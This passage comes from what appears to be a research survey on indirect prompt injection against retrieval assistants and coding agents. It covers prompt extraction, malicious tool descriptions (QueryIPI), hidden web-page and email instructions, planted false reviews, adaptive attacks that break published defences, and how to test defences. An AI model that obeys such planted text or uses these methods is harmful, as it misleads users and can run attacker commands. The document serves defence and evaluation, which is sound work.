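The system prompt is only one of the eight settings in φ. A model can repeat only text that it has received, and many of the other settings never enter the answering model's prompt. OpenWebUI, for example, writes its search queries in a separate model call with its own instructions. The splitter is software that ran when the operator indexed the documents.

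| Setting | How an outsider could learn it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt s | Extraction or publication | Whether the copy is complete and current |
| Model M | Fingerprinting from answers | Close relatives and silent updates |
| Retriever R | Fingerprinting from answers, or public defaults | Retrievers outside the attacker's list, hybrid search |
| Template T | Open-source code; extraction may reveal part of it | The operator's changes |
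| Rewriter W | Public defaults and general documentation | Its instructions and what it adds for each user |
| Splitter C | Public defaults, perhaps the edges of quoted passages | The size and method on a customised system |
| Reranker ρ | Public defaults | Whether the operator uses one, and which |
| Number of chunks k | Public defaults, perhaps the number of cited sources | Chunks that the assistant read but didn't cite |

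The evidence is strong for the first three rows. The other five rely mostly on guesses from defaults, so those settings could well remain secret if the shop has changed them. The attacker also wouldn't know what the victim will ask or which internal documents the collection contains.

The remaining uncertainty is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the attacker can average over it. Someone who has identified the prompt, model and retriever can build surrogates that match the target on all three and vary only the other unknown settings, such as the chunk size and reranker. Each discovery narrows G, the distribution from which the attacker samples configurations.

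### How much does a leaked prompt help?

Xie and colleagues measured this on coding agents, which write software and can run commands on the user's computer. Users can add outside tools to these agents, and the model reads each tool's description. In QueryIPI, the attacker publishes a tool whose description makes the agent run a malicious command, whatever the user asks.

The user's request changes every time, but the agent's internal prompt (its system prompt and the descriptions of its built-in tools) stays the same. Xie and colleagues therefore fit the malicious description to the internal prompt. Let A_s(q; d) be what an agent with internal prompt *s* does when it has read the description *d* and the request *q*. For *n* sample requests and a malicious command *b*, the attacker looks for

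max_d Σ_{i=1}^{n} 1[ A_s(q_i; d) = b ]

where 1[·] is 1 if the agent runs the command and 0 otherwise. An attacker who knows *s* can calculate this sum on a simulated agent. A language model writes a description in the style of the agent's own tools, reads the agent's responses, looks up which rule in the internal prompt caused a refusal, and revises the description. It does so for up to 20 rounds.

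The researchers simulated five commercial agents from their leaked prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the model. The table gives success rates for descriptions optimised on two sample requests and tested on new ones.

| Simulated agent | No internal prompt | Exact internal prompt | Related public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 93% | 80% |
| Copilot | 34% | 70% | 85% |
| Cline | 61% | 71% | 79% |
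| Trae | 1% | 73% | 76% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 43% | 35% |
| Average | 20% | 70% | 71% |

On average, an outdated or similar prompt helped attackers as much as the exact one. An operator who rewords the system prompt after a leak may therefore gain little unless the changes are substantial.

The benefit ranged from 10 percentage points for Cline to 87 for Cursor. Some of it may come from basic facts in the internal prompt, such as the name and call format of the tool that runs commands, rather than from the operator's instructions. The threat model also lets the attacker install a copy of the same agent and test on it, so an attacker without the prompt could still have learned from those tests. Someone who can only post a review for the shop's assistant to read has less information.

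With eight sample requests and the exact prompt, the average success rate in the simulation rose to 87%. The same descriptions succeeded 50% of the time on the real agents, ranging from 34% for Cline to 72% for Trae. The best handwritten attack succeeded 50% of the time in the simulation but 2% of the time on the real products. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop in their own method's success rate to the vendors' undisclosed defences and to differences between the simulated and real agents.

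A leaked prompt would probably help an attacker less with planting a false product claim than with planting a malicious command, because the claim doesn't have to override any instructions or call a tool in the right format. It might help more with token-by-token attacks, because the gradient-based suffixes in *GEO-BENCH* achieved little under a prompt they weren't optimised for.

### The case against relying on secrecy

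Kerckhoffs' principle is that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its method secret. Only the key has to be secret, and users must be able to change it easily. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle in 1883, when he wrote about military ciphers.

OWASP applies similar reasoning to system prompts. Its 2025 list of risks included system prompt leakage, and it advised developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Developers should store passwords elsewhere and enforce permissions in software outside the model. If the shop's assistant can issue refunds, for example, the payment system should check the 30-day limit. Then it won't matter much whether a customer has read the prompt or talked the model out of following it.

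The leaks that Yang and colleagues found support this advice, since developers had put access keys in their prompts, evidently relying on secrecy to protect them. Garra and colleagues likewise recommend that operators stop treating the retriever's identity as a secret and defend against the attacks that knowing it makes possible.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that it doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Some attacks are much less effective when the attacker doesn't know the settings. QueryIPI's success rate was 20% without the internal prompt, compared with 70% with it, and attacks tuned to the wrong retriever often fail completely. If hiding the settings has no downside, there is little reason to give up this protection.

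The answer depends on how much it costs to find them out. For a public help desk, identifying the model takes a handful of questions and identifying the retriever takes about 190. Yang and colleagues extracted most system prompts with queries that anyone could copy. Suppose the prompts of coding agents leaked as often as the applications in that study, 89% of the time, and that QueryIPI's averages applied. The attacker's expected success rate would be

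0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20% ≈ 64%

Secrecy would thus have reduced the success rate by about six percentage points. Rate limits and filters could reduce it more, but they would also affect customers who ask many questions.

If only employees can use an assistant, an outsider can email a document to the company but can't ask the assistant 190 questions, so fingerprinting and extraction are impossible without inside help. Secrecy might then keep the success rate near the lower figure for a long time. It would still fail against a former employee, or if the operator kept the defaults of a well-known product.

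Secrecy also has some drawbacks, because outside researchers can't examine the configuration and an operator who sees few successful attacks may wrongly conclude that the defences work. It makes sense to hide the settings where this does little harm, but to choose them as if attackers already had a copy.

### Does it help to change the settings for every request?

A system prompt is the same for every customer, so an attacker who extracts it once knows it until the operator changes it. An assistant could instead make some choices at random for each request, such as the wording of its instructions, the order of the retrieved passages or the model that answers. An attacker who learned the choices made for one request couldn't use them to predict the choices for the next.

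This kind of randomness is compatible with Kerckhoffs' principle, because the operator could publish the whole procedure, including the prompts and their probabilities, without revealing which prompt the next customer will get. The random choice serves as the key. A secret system prompt is like a single key shared by every customer's chat, and users can get most applications to reveal it by asking.

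But an attack may not need the key. Let P be the distribution from which the operator draws a configuration. If the attacker could see each draw before writing the text, the average success rate would be

E_{φ∼P} [ max_d S(d, φ) ]

An attacker who has to write one text in advance can reach only

max_d E_{φ∼P} [ S(d, φ) ]

The second value can't exceed the first, and the difference is what the attacker loses by being unable to predict the draw. The second expression is the average-case objective from earlier, with the operator's real distribution in place of the attacker's guess G, so attackers who plan for unknown settings are already prepared for random ones.

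The invented example of three false reviews and four prompt templates shows how little it can help to hide which template is drawn. An attacker who saw each draw would pick the best review for that template and succeed 83.75% of the time on average. An attacker who couldn't see the draws would choose text C and succeed 72.5% of the time. The shop would do better to always use template 4 and tell everyone, because even the best review succeeds only 60% of the time against it, and the other three templates are easier to attack.

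Choosing a configuration at random helps most when each configuration resists different attacks. If one attack text works fairly well against all of them, as text B does, no mixture can reduce the attacker's success rate below that text's lowest rate against any single configuration.

Two experiments also suggest that randomness mainly stops attacks designed for one fixed arrangement, though neither tested it as a deliberate defence. ObliInjection worked when 100 reviews appeared in random order, which had defeated two earlier attacks. Confundo still usually succeeded when the target paraphrased both the question and the passages.

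Pasquini and colleagues tested a randomised defence against attackers trying to identify the model. Whenever an answer named a developer or contained a typical refusal, the application replaced it with an answer from a randomly chosen model. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, and worked better than replacing the answer with a fixed sentence. But an attacker who switched to other kinds of questions regained about the same accuracy as before the defence. An attacker could also identify the model well from random everyday requests, although this took more attempts. The operator can't replace the answers to all such requests without ruining the assistant.

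A planted document also gets many chances. Suppose random prompts reduce a false review's success rate to 5% per request. If 50 customers' questions retrieve it and the draws are independent, the chance that it misleads at least one of them is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The shop would still have far fewer misled customers than at a 60% success rate. But a 5% success rate per request is too high if a single success could cause serious damage, such as leaking customers' addresses.

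The case for fresh randomness is strongest when an attacker has to reproduce the random value. The shop's assistant could surround each retrieved passage with a new six-digit code and tell the model that the passage ends only where the code appears again. To fake the end of a passage, an attacker writing a review would have to guess the code, with a one-in-a-million chance per request. The shop could publish this scheme without weakening it. However, the model might still follow an instruction inside the passage, and an attacker can state a false return period in a review without faking the passage's end.

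Some settings are also hard to change for every request. An operator can easily shuffle passages or vary the system prompt's wording, but changing the chunk size or the embedding model means re-indexing the whole collection. The shop could maintain two or three indexes and choose between them at random, at extra cost and with some variation in answer quality. Otherwise these settings will stay the same for weeks or months, which gives a patient customer time to work them out.

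## What has been shown on real products?

Most of the attacks described so far ran on systems the researchers built themselves. Results on real products can be quite different, as Xie and colleagues found with coding agents.

A test on a commercial system may use only a small part of it. Researchers can send text to a commercial model through its programming interface (API), which leaves out the operator's system prompt, query rewriter and retriever. They can also give a finished product a particular page or list to read, which leaves out the search. Attack studies have rarely used a third method, which is to publish a text and see whether the product finds it when someone asks an ordinary question.

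### Attacks typed into 36 applications

*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test on real products and presents an attack called HouYi. The researchers first tried simple injections on ten commercial applications. These worked reliably only on two chatbots, which were already meant to answer questions. An application for analysing decisions rephrased each input before processing it, which stopped the attack from working. Other applications treated the input as data to analyse, required a fixed format or ran out of time before showing a result.

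HouYi gets around such obstacles by learning about the application first. It uses the application normally, has a language model infer from the replies what the application does, writes an injection to fit, and revises the injection based on the responses. In 31 of 36 applications (86%), it stole the system prompt or got the application to do unrelated work at the operator's expense. Ten vendors confirmed the findings, including the maker of the note-taking app Notion.

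These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models of 2023 are out of date. The attacker didn't know the deployment configuration but typed directly into the application and saw its replies. Liu and colleagues excluded attacks through external content. HouYi therefore shows that an attacker who sees the replies can succeed without knowing the configuration, but it doesn't show that a planted document would have worked. The 86% is a share of applications, not of attempts, so it isn't comparable with the attack success rates (ASRs) in later studies.

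### Pages handed to a search assistant

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, tested whether hidden text on a product's web page could move the product up in an assistant's recommendations. They used 50 product categories with eight products each, and tried to promote the product that normally ranked lowest in each category. They developed the text on GPT-4 Turbo under their own prompt template, using a version of TAP, which repeatedly revises an attack based on feedback. On that model, the product rose by 5.0 places on average, or 83% of the distance to the top.

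They then tried the same attacks on Sonar Large Online, a web-connected model that Perplexity offered through its API. They didn't know its prompt template or how it processed web pages. Because the page might be split into pieces, they repeated the hidden text 15 times throughout it. The products rose by 2.9 places on average, or 54% of the distance to the top. The attack was therefore less effective under the unfamiliar configuration but still worked.

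However, Sonar didn't have to find the pages, because the researchers put them on their own server and included the addresses in the prompt. They also couldn't test Perplexity's full search product systematically because it wasn't available through the API, so their evidence about it is anecdotal.

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) tested attacks on two finished search products, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. The researchers created 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news, and some of the pages contained hidden instructions to recommend a particular product. When an invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended it 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% with one. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time.

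They also tested what happens when several sellers attack at once. With four competing products, each seller gained by attacking, whatever the others did, but all of them did worse when attacks became common. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks.

The pages didn't rank highly enough to appear in ordinary searches, so Nestaas and colleagues told the assistants to search the researchers' own website. This kept the experiment from affecting other people's results, but real customers rarely ask questions that way. The researchers report that the attack also worked with more general queries that didn't name the website, but they treated getting a page into the top search results as a separate problem, which an attacker would have to solve with traditional search engine optimisation.

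### Which stage did each study test?

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies of how content gets into AI answers, covering both ordinary optimisation and attacks. It ranks evidence on five levels, with field trials that measure effects on real visits or purchases at the top and tests with a fixed set of documents at the bottom. Tests that give a commercial system particular web addresses or files are in the middle, because they can show what happens after retrieval but not whether the system would have found the content.

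Martinez's survey places Pfrommer and colleagues' Sonar test at the stage after retrieval. It calls the study by Nestaas and colleagues the strongest published demonstration across several commercial systems, although the researchers controlled the pages. The survey also cites a study of 112 startups, in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the startups' products by name but mentioned them in only 3.32% of answers to general questions about what to use. A test that points an assistant to the right website may therefore greatly overestimate how often customers would see the page.

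Ordinary publishers also have trouble getting AI assistants to find their pages. In one study that Martinez reviews, a website changed some of its pages to make them more visible to assistants. Visits from ChatGPT to the site rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the unchanged pages also rose 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was growing. After accounting for this growth, the researchers estimated that the changes had raised visits by a factor of 1.82, but a check for false effects could not rule out chance. None of the 45 studies showed that a technique made assistants find a page more often across several platforms and over a long period.

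### Why CORE's results don't show discovery

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called CORE, which has much higher success rates. CORE moved a chosen product into the top five in 91.4% of trials, into the top three in 86.6% and into first place in 80.3%. The tests used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3, with products from 15 categories.

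For each test, the researchers collected ten results from Amazon's search in advance and gave the model this fixed list instead of having it search for products. The attacker always promoted the last product on the list, which never reached the top five without an attack.

One version of CORE adds an invented customer review to the product's text, submits the full list of products to the model, and revises the review until the resulting ranking is close enough to the desired one. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but must know all the competing products and see the model's rankings. Someone who edits a product page on Amazon wouldn't know which nine other products will appear next to it, or what ranking instructions a shopping assistant's system prompt contains.

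The fixed list also guarantees that the model reads the edited text. For a product to come first in a real answer, the assistant has to run a search, the search has to return the product, and the model has to prefer it:

P(first) = P(search) × P(in the ten | search) × P(first | in the ten)

CORE's 80.3% estimates only the last factor, the chance that a product comes first once it is in the top ten. If an assistant searches in half of the relevant conversations and the product is in the top ten in 5% of those searches, it would come first in about 2% of those conversations (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.803).

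Editing the text could also make the product harder to find. Martinez describes a test called SAGEO Arena, in which documents had to pass through retrieval and reranking before a model could cite them. Rewriting only a page's main text to make it more visible in answers reduced its presence in the top 20 search results by about 9%, in the top ten after reranking by 16%, and its citations by 6%. A rewrite that helps a document once it is in the prompt can therefore do harm overall.

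The 0% baseline is evidence that search rank matters. Jin and colleagues attribute it to the models' tendency to keep the order of the list they receive. CORE can overcome that tendency for the tenth product, but it can't help a product in fortieth place, because the model never sees it.

### Two public competitions

Competitions can show what many skilled people achieve with limited knowledge. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's competition, which simulated an assistant that reads a user's email. Both competitions used real models in simulated settings, not live products.

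| | Gray Swan's competition | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 464 | 839 |
| Attempts | 271,588 | 461,640 |
| Models | 13 | 2 |
| Attacker's goal | A harmful action, usually also hidden from the user | An unauthorised email |
| What participants could see | The earlier conversation, the exact action required, the tools used so far and the model's responses | The retrieval settings, how the defences worked and which steps of an attack had succeeded |
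| What they couldn't see | The model's name and the full tool definitions | The system prompt, the exact tool name and the model's output |
| Successful attempts | 0.5–8.5%, depending on the model | Under 1% in the main phase |

In Gray Swan's competition, Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least. Opus still failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. The organisers call the attack success rates an upper bound because a real attacker would usually know less about the conversation and the tools.

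That description fits what the participants knew, but the competition's success rates count every failed experiment, while a real attacker would use only attacks that had already worked. When the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, the success rate ranged from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B. The competition's rate per attempt can therefore be far below the success rate of a finished attack.

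LLMail-Inject shows more clearly where attacks fail, because the organisers recorded each step. In the main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, participants submitted about 371,000 emails. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of these, and the defences missed 180,000. Of those, only 7,200 made the model call the email tool, and 3,000 did so with both the right address and the right content.

Evading the defences seems to have made the attacks weaker. About 19% of the emails that the defences detected made the model call the tool, compared with 4% of those they missed. An attack that gives clear orders is more likely to work but also easier to recognise.

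The high retrieval rate is less informative. In two of the four levels, the assistant always read the attacker's email. In the other two, it selected the ten most relevant emails from a small set, and participants knew the retrieval settings. Getting an email retrieved would be harder in a real mailbox with thousands of messages. Chang and colleagues found that ordinary malicious text was never retrieved from the large collections they tested.

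Participants also received feedback on every attempt, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant wouldn't get. Teams that succeeded needed an average of 89 attempts against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as a judge. An attacker who sent one employee several hundred suspicious emails would probably be noticed.

A successful attack, though, could still work after a considerable change of configuration. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the competition on GPT-4o, which participants hadn't targeted, and 58% succeeded. The researchers then turned the email assistant into a coding agent whose system prompt, tools and task were all different, and 37% of the attacks still succeeded unchanged.

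### What is already on the web

The largest count so far comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for phrases typical of injections and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million. These pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million websites in the sample. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections.

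Most of the injections were very simple. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and 99% directly told the model to abandon its task. The most common template was a request for random numbers. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and technical headers.

Website operators had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites, often to disrupt or identify bots that copy content rather than to attack users. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted material, roughly 1,500 to improve the reputation of a product, person or source, and only 13 to steal data.

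Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks, experiments, and attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away. It found no significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers had published, but the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Both searches started from known phrases, so they were more likely to find crude injections than subtle ones. They would miss a fluent false claim like those Confundo produces, since it contains no instruction. The archive also leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. The counts are therefore minimums, and more skilled attackers could already be at work without being counted.

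Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections had any effect by giving 100 of them to 13 models that had been asked to summarise the page. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models did so in 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. Commercial models with undisclosed weights did so in five of 800 trials across all formats.

Attackers also can't see whether an assistant gives its model a page as plain text or as HTML, and this made a large difference. Across all models, attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time with plain text but 1.1% with HTML, which can show a model that the text was hidden. An assistant that strips out the HTML code to save space may therefore make hidden instructions look like ordinary content. These tests covered only summarisation, so they don't show how often complete web agents would take a harmful action.

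Some criminals have also tried to make AI agents more likely to find their sites by manipulating search rankings. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two such campaigns, both discovered by the security company Zscaler. One site imitated the documentation of a programming library and told agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings.

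Zscaler tested its own agent on these sites with 26 models, and four of the models made the fraudulent payment. Two models accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine, but none did when they could compare it with the real one. The test shows that the pages could work on some models once an agent had opened them, but not that any victim's agent had found them or paid.

### What is already in email

In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing email that targeted both the recipient and their AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email contained a conventional malicious attachment and hidden instructions that could make an assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden instructions for an assistant to add a false request to change a supplier's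 payment details.

Barracuda didn't say how common the campaign was, and the report gives no confirmed case of an assistant following the instructions. Such an attack is possible, since Microsoft registered a vulnerability in its M365 Copilot assistant in 2025 that an attacker could exploit through email, but that isn't evidence that criminals have used it successfully.

### Do attackers who publish widely need to simulate configurations?

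An attacker who publishes a text where thousands of assistants may read it doesn't need to simulate any of them, because their configurations vary widely and the text only has to work on some. If assistants read a page 10,000 times and follow its instructions 1.6% of the time, the attack succeeds 160 times without simulation. Simulation might raise the rate to 5%, which would mean 500 successes, but the extra 340 have to justify the work, and for a prank they probably don't.

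This may partly explain why the injections on the web are so simple. Website operators who want to annoy bots also don't have to worry about retrieval, because the bots visit their sites anyway. But someone who wants to influence answers about rain jackets has to get search engines to return their pages, however widely they publish them. The campaigns that Zscaler found did this with conventional search manipulation, which doesn't require a simulated assistant.

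Attackers can also reuse what has worked elsewhere. In Gray Swan's competition, one participant made 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models by minimally changing a single template. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques from LLMail-Inject, without testing or revising them. Ninety succeeded on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2. The 2% success rate on GPT-5.2 is poor for an attack on one person but could be enough for a mass campaign.

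Publishing attack text widely has disadvantages too. Reused text is easy to recognise, as the searches of the web archive show, and a vendor could stop an attack on many assistants at once by updating a popular model. An attacker who wants to promote a particular product on Bing or Perplexity could instead test a page on the real service, which would give more accurate results than any simulation. Nestaas and colleagues tested their attacks this way.

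Simulation is most useful to an attacker with one target that outsiders can't query, such as a company's internal assistant. The attacker can't practise on it and may get only a few chances to plant a document before someone notices, so they would have good reason to prepare a text that works under many configurations. But such an attack would be the least likely to appear in a search of the public web.

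## How should a defence be tested when the attacker's knowledge is uncertain?

The shop's next attacker might be a stranger who posts one review or a former employee who remembers every setting. Suppose the shop is considering a filter that removes suspicious passages before the model reads them, and the vendor reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% with the filter on. To interpret that figure, the shop needs to know which deployment configuration the vendor used, how often the same attacks succeeded in that configuration without the filter, and what the test attacker knew.

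### Two opposite errors

A defence can look strong because the test attacks would have failed anyway. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, document splitting and a reranker cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 88% to 13%. If a vendor then added a filter and measured 2%, it might advertise a fall from 88% to 2%, although the filter had contributed only the last 11 percentage points.

Testing on a pipeline that leaves out too much can cause the opposite error. In the earlier example, researchers who put the planted review in the prompt by hand could report an 80% success rate when the review would mislead only 8% of customers. The shop might then pay for protection it doesn't need.

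A simplified test doesn't always favour the attacker, though. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven laboratory tasks with 30 real system prompts, drawn at random from over 200 that developers had written for customised versions of ChatGPT. On Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded 11.86% of the time on the laboratory tasks and 32.04% under the real prompts. The researchers think this is because the real prompts are more general and set fewer limits on what a user may ask, so an injected task can pass for another request from the user.

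They then tested defences with a smaller set of injected tasks. Of the three defences in the table, SecAlign did best on the laboratory tasks, but StruQ did best under the real prompts.

| Defence | ASR, laboratory tasks | ASR, real system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.93% | 33.36% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text | 4.23% | 23.56% |
| SecAlign, which trains the model to resist | 0.39% | 10.18% |
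| StruQ, which also trains the model | 1.16% | 0.30% |

A low ASR can also mean that the assistant has stopped working. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of 13 defences on an agent that handled simulated banking, travel and office tasks. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time and the agent completed 80.0% of its tasks when nobody attacked it. One combination of four defences cut the ASR to 0.0%, but the agent then completed only 5.0% of its tasks. In 30 of the 38 failed tasks, the defences had interfered with each other, for example when one rewrote text that another needed to check.

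All these errors are easy to make when a report gives an ASR without the configuration behind it. In *GEO-BENCH*, the same suffixes on the same model gained five times as much under one evaluation script as under another. Let S₀(d, φ) be the success rate of a planted text *d* under configuration φ without the defence, and S_D(d, φ) the rate with it. The defence's effect on that text is

S₀(d, φ) − S_D(d, φ)

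A report needs to include S₀ and S_D, both measured under the same φ, and the assistant's accuracy without an attack. If S₀ is close to zero, even a very low S_D doesn't show that the defence works.

### A grid of attackers and configurations

The shop could avoid mixing up different questions by testing attackers with different amounts of knowledge against several configurations. Each attacker in the table has everything the one in the row above has, plus something more.

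| Test attacker | Additional knowledge | Question about the shop's own configuration | Question about a random sample of configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Public information only | How much harm should the shop expect from planted reviews today? | How much harm should a vendor expect across all its customers? |
| With feedback | Answers from the defended assistant, up to a set number | What could a persistent customer achieve? | Does the defence hold up when attackers can practise on it? |
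| Configuration known | All of φ | Would the shop be safe if its settings leaked? | Does the defence work only while the settings are secret? |
| Defence known | The defence's method and parameters | Would the shop be safe after a complete leak? | Does the defence hold up without any secrecy? |

For each cell, the testers would let the attacker develop a text with the permitted access. They would then freeze the text and try it on new questions, with and without the defence. Freezing matters because an attack that worked once may not work again. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, replayed 62 successful attack sequences. When replayed against the models they had originally fooled, 67.2% of the replays succeeded, compared with 11.8% against other models.

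An ideal attacker would never do worse with more knowledge. If the measured ASR falls from one row to the next, the better-informed attacker probably searched badly, so the testers should improve the attack before they trust the lower figure.

To estimate today's expected harm, the shop also has to guess how common each type of attacker is. Suppose 90% of attempts come from blind attackers, 9% from customers who practise, and 1% from people who know everything, and the tests give success rates of 2%, 20% and 60%. The expected success rate is

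0.90 × 2% + 0.09 × 20% + 0.01 × 60% = 4.2%

None of the three test results is close to this figure, so using any one of them as a forecast would badly mislead the shop.

### What an attacker gains from feedback

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for running the same attacks against different defences. It uses 13 datasets covering question answering, summarisation, RAG and code. The attacker tries to insert phishing links, promote products, falsely tell users that they have lost access, or fake a system failure.

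Their adaptive attack needs only the defended system's responses. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, rewrites the injected instruction in ten styles and tries each version. If none works, it revises them, making the instruction less conspicuous when the defence detected or removed it and more forceful when the answering model ignored it.

The table compares this attack with a fixed one that combines several well-known tricks. The last column gives the average score (1 is best) on ordinary tasks without an attack.

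| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack | Score without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | 0.74 |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 86% | 0.74 |
| SecAlign++ | 7% | 21% | 0.58 |
| DataFilter | 22% | 58% | 0.63 |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 92% | 0.74 |
| DataSentinel | 12% | 45% | 0.55 |
| PromptGuard | 25% | 92% | 0.66 |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 1% | 0.15 |
| PIGuard | 22% | 79% | 0.72 |

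PISanitizer does much worse than SecAlign++ against the adaptive attack. If it were tested only on the fixed attack, it would look like the obvious choice, because it blocks nearly every attempt without reducing accuracy. Attention Tracker resists both attacks but makes the assistant almost useless.

The adaptive attack stops at its first success, so its higher ASR reflects many attempts as well as feedback. Jain and colleagues separated these effects in three scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts who could see its earlier attempts and the model's responses succeeded in 13 of 36 trials. An attacker with as many attempts but no memory of them succeeded in none. Across all 21 scenarios, the first attempt succeeded in at most 1% of trials against each of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of trials respectively.

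*PIArena* places the injected text directly in the model's context, so its figures leave out retrieval. Its feedback is also more realistic for an attacker who can use the assistant than for one who posts a review and never opens the chat. The shop should therefore place these results in the second row of the grid. To predict how many customers a planted review would mislead, it would have to multiply them by the chance that the review is retrieved.

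### When the attacker knows the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose the attack most likely to defeat each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. Their automated attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, or a search in which a language model rewrote the most promising texts. They also ran a competition with over 500 human participants.

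| Type of defence | Defences tested | Result of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Success rates of 95% or more |
| Further training of the model | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for the others |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the others |
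| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time, up to 95% for MELON |

These attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. Their success rate against MetaSecAlign was 96%, up from 2% for fixed attacks on the same set of agent tasks. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the rate rose from as little as 1% to over 95%. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

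The test of MELON shows how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a dummy one. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, they probably came from an injected instruction. The attacker's search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this check and 95% with full knowledge of it. Keeping the defence secret therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points, much less than the attacker had already gained by searching.

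These defences came with different benchmarks, so readers can't use the table to rank them. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its own rules. The results also aren't estimates of how often real attackers would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. For example, the attacker received the confidence scores of three of the detectors, which the shop would never show a customer.

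Zhan, Fang and colleagues found the same pattern in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight defences they tested, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

Some defence papers now report results for attackers with different levels of knowledge. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) presents a filter that keeps only the parts of the retrieved text most relevant to the question. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 3.31% of the time on the paper's benchmark of long documents, but an attacker who knew the algorithm and all its parameters reached 23.20%. A shop could use the lower figure to estimate current harm and the higher one to plan for a leak of the filter's details.

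### Instructions and false claims need separate tests

A defence may also fail against an attacker who knows nothing about it, because the attack takes a form the defence's designers didn't expect. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the thresholds of three detectors on ordinary typed prompts, aiming for 1% false alarms, and kept them fixed while changing the kind of attack. The share of attacks the detectors missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

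This matters for the shop because a reviewer who wants to mislead customers doesn't need to write an instruction. When Geng and colleagues planted false answers to questions from Natural Questions, PISanitizer cut the success rate only from 81% to 67%. With plain injected instructions on the same dataset, the rate was 10%.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, which kept the harmful outcome the same and varied only how the planted text argued for it. The attacker was a legitimate participant, such as a buyer in a refund dispute, who knew how the environment generally worked but not the exact task the agent would receive. A defence that removes suspicious content reduced the success rate of direct instructions from 15.0% to 2.4%, but reduced that of false claims about the current facts, such as the authorised size of the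 refund, only from 18.6% to 12.1%.

Testers should therefore run each row of the grid with both instructions and false claims, and report the two sets of results separately. A single average would depend on how many of each the testers happened to include.

### Equal query budgets

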